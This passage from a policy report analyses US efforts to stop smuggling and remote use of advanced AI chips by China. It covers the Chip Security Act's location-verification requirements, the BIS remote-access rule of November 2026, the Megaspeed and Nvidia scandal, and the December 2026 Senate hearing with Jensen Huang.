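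They suggested letting companies choose their own method at first, then having BIS either mandate the best one after a test period or keep the choice open. The Act's list of acceptable mechanisms would allow this. They also wanted one body to keep a record of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner, but the Act makes this record optional.

The CSET study also recommended that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would not meet that standard, because Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the servers that check them.

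For the government, the bill looks cheap. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time staff, at an average of $240,000 a year each:

10 × $240,000 × 5 years = $12 million

That covers writing regulations, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, but it does not mention a programme of inspections abroad. If Commerce relied on pings and had to investigate hundreds of alarms a week, 10 people would probably be too few.

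The Congressional Budget Office also found that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which such costs get special attention in Congress. But this estimate is a poor guide to the cost of securing the chips, because the office does not count new licence conditions as mandates, since companies have no right to an export licence. It counted only the requirement that unlicensed companies supply information, most of which they would already have.

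### Is the requirement feasible, and is it safe?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has objected to the bill's requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia, the association's best-known member, privately told him that the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to a November 2026 Newsroom America summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

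Foster helped write the bill, so he has an interest in presenting it as practical. His account is still believable, because Nvidia had built tracking software by December 2025 and announced a year later that it would require some foreign customers to use it. A company would not normally require customers to use a technology it considered infeasible.

The two statements could also both be true. The association speaks for many companies, some of which may lack Nvidia's system for proving a chip's identity. The association's objection was also stronger in May 2025, when companies faced a 180-day deadline and the bill did not list audits as an alternative. It is much weaker against the later versions, which do list audits, because there is little doubt that inspectors can count chips.

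Another objection is that tracking would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that built-in location verification could compromise the systems the chips power and affect allies that rely on American technology. Any new function that answers outside messages gives attackers something else to probe. If every chip uses the same function, one flaw could affect all of them.

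Supporters can reply that a location check needs very little access. The chip only has to sign a random number, so it need not accept commands or reveal its owner's data. Nvidia's newer chips already sign information about themselves so that customers can detect tampering. The June amendment directs Commerce to prioritize reducing cybersecurity and confidentiality risks when it considers stronger mechanisms, and does not direct it to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The 2025 drafts did not include the word "meaningfully", so the protection is now slightly weaker.

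I think the reply is mostly convincing about pings but less so about the central record. Even if the chips themselves were secure, a list of the location and user of every advanced American chip abroad would be valuable to spies and perhaps to military planners. The Commerce Department would have to protect that list for years.

### The GAIN AI Act and the defence bill of 2025

Few bills on a subject this narrow get their own floor vote in both houses, so sponsors usually try to attach them to the NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Huizenga prepared his August 2025 draft for the fiscal 2026 NDAA, but the final law did not include the Chip Security Act.

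The bigger fight that year was over the GAIN AI Act, by the Republican senator Jim Banks of Indiana. It would have made American chipmakers offer their advanced AI chips to American firms before selling them to China and other "countries of concern". On 4 September 2025, Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed adding it to the NDAA, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025).

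Nvidia, backed by the White House, successfully lobbied to remove the measure (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Banks later told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. That figure comes from an opponent, but it is small compared with the $2.4 billion Nvidia made from selling less advanced chips to China in a single quarter of 2026.

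The idea of serving American buyers first survived in a condition BIS imposed in January 2026, which required exporters of H200s to certify that their sales to China would not delay American orders. BIS can drop that condition at any time, whereas only Congress could have repealed the GAIN AI Act if it had passed.

### From the committee to the 2027 defence bill

The Chip Security Act had support from both parties from the start. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, lists eight original House sponsors, four from each party. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version.

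The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42–0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, which made the bill seem more urgent.

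The administration's position is less clear, as the White House does not seem to have publicly endorsed the bill or threatened to veto it. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill supported Trump's AI Action Plan and had benefited from the administration's "technical assistance". Agencies often give such help on bills they do not endorse. The plan recommends only exploring location verification, so a law that required it would go further.

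By July, supporters wanted to put three chip measures into the fiscal 2027 NDAA. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the Chinese government's objection. Besides the Chip Security Act, the package contains two bills that could affect Nvidia and its suppliers much more:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it covers Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad.
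- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls.

These descriptions come from Faisal, who also reports that negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned such servicing. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026) gives the bill's full name as the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act.

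The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, offered a related amendment in June. Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would write a licence requirement for chip exports to countries of concern into the 2018 Act, so BIS could no longer remove the requirement just by changing its own regulations.

The House passed its defence bill, the NDAA, on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The bill authorises about $1.15 trillion in spending and contains the SAVE America Act, a Republican measure on voter eligibility that most Democrats oppose. The NDAA nearly always passes, but a chip measure included in it can get caught up in disputes unrelated to chips.

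Opponents of the chip measures made a similar argument. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, urged Congress in November to keep the defence bill free of provisions that could harm the AI chip industry. Lawmakers have less chance to debate a measure when it is part of a huge package. But the objection is weaker for the Chip Security Act than for many such additions, because a committee had already considered and approved the Act.

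### Where the bill stood on 5 December 2026

The Senate Banking Committee has jurisdiction over export controls, so its chairman, Tim Scott, could hold up the package even after the leaders of both houses had agreed to it. Political Wire noted that he first signalled his support on 3 December. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed.

Scott agreed shortly before opening the hearing at which Huang testified. In his opening statement, which Hendrix published, Scott complained that smugglers were diverting chips and that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Chip Security Act would mainly help with the smuggling. The remote access provisions are in the AI Overwatch Act, which is one reason to pass the bills together.

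Nvidia's public position also seems to have softened. At the hearing, Banks asked Huang how he could now be "for it" after lobbying so hard the year before. Elizabeth Warren supports all three bills and said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The Chip Security Act might not achieve that, because Faisal reports that it would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring, so counting chips at the buyer's site may be enough to comply.

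Negotiators expected to release the defence package within days. Both houses would then have to pass it, and Trump would have to sign it. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him. The AI Overwatch Act gives him more reason to object than the Chip Security Act does, because it would take away his power to offer Blackwell chips to Beijing.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. If negotiators dropped the Chip Security Act at the last minute, Huizenga and Foster would have to reintroduce it and take it through committee again.

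## What changed after the Nvidia smuggling scandal of November 2026?

The Trump administration responded to the scandal mainly with a general rule. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licences to send advanced chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion, and to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS also blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the allegations, and Nvidia reorganised its compliance staff. The rule relies on licences, customer checks and reports, and does not seem to require any changes to the chips themselves.

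### Charges, allegations and denials

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, with diverting chips to China. The indictment is not a finding of guilt, and it concerned the co-founder rather than Nvidia. It still matters for policy because Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, data-centre operators and cloud companies, any of which could divert a chip long after Nvidia had lawfully sold it.

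The Megaspeed allegations involve Nvidia more directly because Megaspeed was its customer. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, helped broker $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were less than $3.3 billion in the two quarters to October 2026. If a little over a quarter of the Megaspeed chips went to China, Megaspeed would have diverted about as much as Nvidia legally sold there in those two quarters.

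Nobody has proved that any of them did. The Justice Department asked the Commerce Department for the case and opened a criminal investigation, according to a New York Times report summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). No charges against Megaspeed appear to be public, and the company denies wrongdoing and says its shipments follow all American and local laws. Prosecutors have also subpoenaed Nvidia in criminal smuggling cases, but as a witness rather than the focus, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

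Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive for 11 days because of the allegations. He had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board announced an inquiry on 8 November, and he resigned four days later (Martin 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*).

On 17 November the board ruled out his return, and on 23 November it voted unanimously to reinstate him. According to *'I can't wait to get back to work'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the board had by then heard from senior US officials and said it was confident that he posed no national security risk. A committee of independent directors is still investigating, so the board settled the security question before its own inquiry had finished. It also relied partly on an administration whose handling of Megaspeed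 was in dispute.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate, Huang (2026) denied ever giving Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information. He wrote that he had not believed she was a spy and that the government had never given him a defensive briefing about her. He also wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China.

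Huang's account of Megaspeed is harder to assess. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying when he said that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion, and he answered that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. But he also told Senator Mike Rounds that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025 because Nvidia's staff had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and got the impression that it "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

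Both statements could be true, because a seller can be suspicious of a customer without believing it has broken the law. Still, "no evidence of diversion" means little if the customer stopped the seller from looking.

The boxes also show a limit of relying on inspectors to count chips, because an inspector can count only what the operator lets him see. If each chip had to answer a signed ping, officials could learn that some chips were not answering without opening a box. They could not tell from the missing answer whether a chip was new and still in its packaging or in Shenzhen, but they would have a list of specific serial numbers to ask about.

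### The blacklisting of Megaspeed

On 23 November 2026, hours after Huang's return, BIS filed the rule that added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its main blacklist. Under the terms quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the seven companies need a licence for anything covered by the export regulations, and BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial.

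The stated reason for blacklisting the companies is a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diversion, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Bot Mutiny points out that the rule contains no finding that they diverted anything. BIS needs much less evidence to blacklist a company than a prosecutor needs to convict one, so blacklisting is faster than prosecution but also easier to misuse.

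The listing was slow this time, coming 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the list, and Commerce publishes the result. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that his department and others had agreed on listing Megaspeed but that Commerce "has the pen" (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). His remark fits the reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled action against suspected diversion.

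Megaspeed could try to get around the listing with a new subsidiary, since BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule that would have prevented this. But a new subsidiary in Singapore would now have more trouble buying chips because of the rule BIS issued the week before.

### Why renting chips was legal

BIS had said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, and it reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In this view, a company exported something only if it sent goods abroad or let somebody obtain the software or technology. A customer in Beijing who logs in to a data centre in Malaysia gets the results of a calculation, but not the chip or its design.

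This position was reasonable in 2009, when few people thought of rented computing power as a strategic good. By the 2020s, it meant that a Chinese company could lawfully rent thousands of restricted chips abroad that it could not buy for its own data centre.

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), doesn't declare that renting is an export. It regulates the shipment of the chip according to how somebody will use it:

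1. Before shipping, the exporter has to find out whom the data centre serves, including who owns those customers directly or indirectly.
2. If the exporter knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, it needs a licence.
3. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence, because export law treats a change in a chip's use as a transfer.

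"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, so an exporter cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS will review these applications case by case. Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement still applies when a foreign company builds the American chip into a larger product, however small the chip's share of the product's value.

Because the rule covers exports and transfers abroad, it probably does not apply to data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company that loses its supplier in Malaysia might therefore be able to rent from a data centre in Virginia, though American officials could more easily inspect that data centre and subpoena its records.

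### The threshold of 12 million TPP

Relatively few chips are enough to reach the threshold. It takes about 758 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832), which would cost about $19 million at $25,000 each. Fewer are needed if the chips are newer. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so around 200 would reach the threshold. Nvidia puts 72 in a rack, so three full racks would exceed it.

BIS wrote that it wanted to control computing power at a level useful for "training or running" advanced models. For training, 758 H200s is a cautious limit. Each does about 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of the theoretical peak:

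758 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second

At that speed, training a model that needs 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights, would take more than ten years. The limit makes more sense for running models or developing smaller ones, since a few hundred chips can serve a finished model to many users.

A low limit also makes it harder for a customer to build up a large cluster by renting small pieces. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. But suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H200s from each of 20 unconnected operators:

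20 × 700 = 14,000 chips

No single operator would exceed the threshold. The company would struggle to train one large model this way, because training requires the chips to exchange data constantly and connecting the sites might make them "linked". It could easily run finished models on the chips.

### The five countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS judged that these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

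| | Remote-access control | Five-country control |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Chips for a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau | Advanced chips sent to or transferred within the five countries |
| Where it applies | Data centres anywhere abroad | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems | Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, if the exporter files reports |

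The American exemption covers much of the market, because American cloud firms are among the largest buyers of AI chips in the region. It also gives them an advantage, since a Malaysian cloud company must wait for a licence while an American competitor nearby can take delivery as soon as the exporter is ready to make the required reports. BIS can defend the difference on security grounds, because a company with most of its business in the United States has more to lose by cheating. But a government in the region could fairly suspect that the rule also protects American market share.

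The remote-access control also applies to companies headquartered in the United States. An American cloud firm would need a licence for chips at its data centre in Johor if it planned to rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers.

BIS also warned governments that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Export rules rarely threaten import restrictions, and the threat gives American negotiators something to bargain with. A government accused of tolerating evasion could offer better customs checks, or it could offer investment, as the UAE did before BIS exempted its main buyers in July.

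Chip factories already had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip. The rule removed some of the ways designers in certain countries could prove otherwise. This change targets front companies that order chips from foreign factories, as Sophgo probably did for Huawei. The rule also formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Ninety days for existing customers

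Data centres that already rented more than the threshold to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

That threat is oddly mild, since BIS would normally fine a company for breaking a licence requirement. BIS may have no legal grounds for a fine, because if the chips arrived before the rule and the data centre has had the same customers ever since, nobody has exported or transferred anything that BIS could punish. BIS can still refuse to let the operator buy more chips, and a cloud company that can't buy new chips will soon lose its customers.

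Morrison Foerster noted that in the rule, BIS also makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. BIS may want to keep open the possibility that some of these arrangements were already illegal. Their illegality would be hard to reconcile with the 2009 opinion, at least for operators that only rented out chips they had lawfully bought.

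The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Operators are most likely to challenge the definition of a linked site and the threshold.

### Who wrote the rule

BIS made an unusual statement about its own rule. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI, under an executive order.)

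Agencies often write rules under pressure from the White House, but they rarely say publicly that another department did the writing. The 2018 Act gives the Commerce Secretary the power to control exports, but according to this statement, he issued a major rule that two other bodies had drafted and ordered.

The timing supports the statement, because BIS dated its press release ten days after the Oval Office meeting at which Trump reportedly approved curbs on diversion over Lutnick's objections. If those reports are right, Bessent, who had wanted the curbs, secured them by taking over the drafting.

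The statement is probably incomplete, though. The rule runs to 132 pages and amends ten parts of the export regulations, which is a lot to draft from scratch in ten days. Wiley called it "long-awaited", so BIS staff had probably done much of the work earlier. The rule also lists two BIS officials as contacts for questions. The press release may therefore be better evidence of who forced the rule's release than of who drafted it. Commerce may also have used the press release to tell unhappy companies and governments where to complain.

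The Treasury and the National Security Council could push the rule through, but BIS will decide licence applications, answer companies' questions and choose which violations to pursue. That gives Lutnick plenty of ways to soften the curbs if he really opposed them. Even if he did not, BIS has to handle the new applications with far fewer licensing officers than it had in 2024.

### Can paperwork enforce it?

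The rule does not seem to mandate hardware security features. BIS's summary mentions licences, "robust due diligence" and reports, but no location check, tamper check or other security function on the chip. Neither Morrison Foerster nor Wiley mentions any such function.

This is more sensible than it looks for remote access, which location checks cannot detect, because the best evidence is in the operator's business records. A cloud company must know how many chips each customer uses to bill them, and it usually knows who pays. BIS can demand those records and compare them with the number of chips the operator has bought.

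The records are much less reliable if the customer conceals its owner. A company registered in Singapore may have a parent in the Cayman Islands whose money comes from Hangzhou. Banks face the same problem with money laundering, and criminals still get past them despite their larger compliance departments and decades of practice. A diligent operator will catch careless customers and perhaps some careful ones.

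The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopping site or social network shows each user, is harder to police. BIS exempted these systems because it did not think they posed the same threat, and the exemption should help companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run them on an enormous scale. But the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, and the bill for using them would be the same in both cases.

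The exemption depends on what the chips are computing, which BIS can't yet measure well. The operator could ask the customer for a written statement or watch for suspicious patterns in power use and network traffic. Workload verification built into the chip would give stronger evidence, but BIS does not seem to have asked for it.

Paperwork is least effective when the operator is dishonest. If the allegations about Megaspeed are true, the company that held the records was diverting the chips, and requiring it to fill out a form about its customers would not have stopped it. A location check would have been useful in that case because the evidence comes from the chip instead of its owner.

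The five-country control makes such a check easier to impose, because it brings many sales to Southeast Asia back under licensing. BIS could now approve chips for a Malaysian or Thai cloud company on the condition that the company runs Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence or an independent equivalent. It could also publish that condition for all applicants when it revises the rule after the comment period. The condition would not apply to American companies as long as they kept their exemption.

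### The Senate hearing of 3 December

Huang was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America’s AI Advantage* hearing, two days after House lawmakers had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. His most important statement for policy was that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", Mollman reported. In May 2025 Nvidia's critics still had to argue that enough smuggling was happening to justify legislation, but by December 2026 its chief executive accepted under public questioning that smuggling was happening, though he did not estimate how many chips had been smuggled.

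Huang also wrote that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". He has a point, since Nvidia cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia, compel a bank to hand over records or arrest anybody. But Nvidia, unlike the government, can design its chips to prove their identity and location. A law requiring this of every chipmaker could also help Nvidia, because it would no longer have to fear losing customers to a less demanding competitor.

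The company has made several changes since the scandal. According to Huang's statement, they include:

- a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, both new posts;
- a new board committee to oversee national security and export controls;
- a chief security officer who reports directly to Huang;
- stronger physical and computer security, and more staff training.

These changes could help with the kind of failure Huang described. A customer that hides boxes from inspectors should prompt an investigation, and a senior officer with that job is more likely to start one than a sales manager whose division benefits from billions of dollars in orders. The new officers' effectiveness depends on whether they can refuse a large sale over the objections of the people who negotiated it, and Huang did not say in the statement who would make the final decision.

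Most of the reorganisation also leaves the government relying on what Nvidia reports about itself. The board committee has the best chance of being independent of management, but it belongs to a board that changed its mind about Huang in six days. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate committee, asked whether companies could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". He also demanded that Nvidia preserve all documents related to the affair, according to Hendrix's transcript. Scott and Warren signalled that they were open to subpoenaing Nvidia's whole board.

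### The subpoena for Lutnick

The senators were interested in the Commerce Department as well as Nvidia. An earlier date for Lutnick's testimony had fallen through, and it took repeated negotiations, subpoena threats and help from the White House to get him to agree to 17 December. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, wanted a guarantee that Lutnick would appear. At the hearing, the committee authorised Scott to subpoena him without another vote if he does not. Lotz and Pantazi reported that nobody audibly objected.

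Senators rarely prepare to compel testimony from a cabinet member of their own party. The senators will probably ask why Commerce took so long to act on Megaspeed and what Lutnick did with a highly classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship. The memo reportedly reached him while his department was clearing chip sales to companies with Chinese ties.

Lutnick may also face questions about how much Nvidia helped write the rules. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had told Congress the day before that Commerce gave him direct access to shape export control rules before they came out. Kim also said that Teter had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance.

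This is one senator's account of another man's testimony, and Lotz and Pantazi do not specify which drafts he meant. Agencies have good reasons to consult the companies that understand a technology, and BIS has formal committees to do so. Sharing drafts with the Chinese buyers the controls are meant to restrict is much harder to justify, because it would give them time to stockpile chips or rearrange their contracts. BIS has cited the same stockpiling risk as its reason for not showing drafts to the American public.
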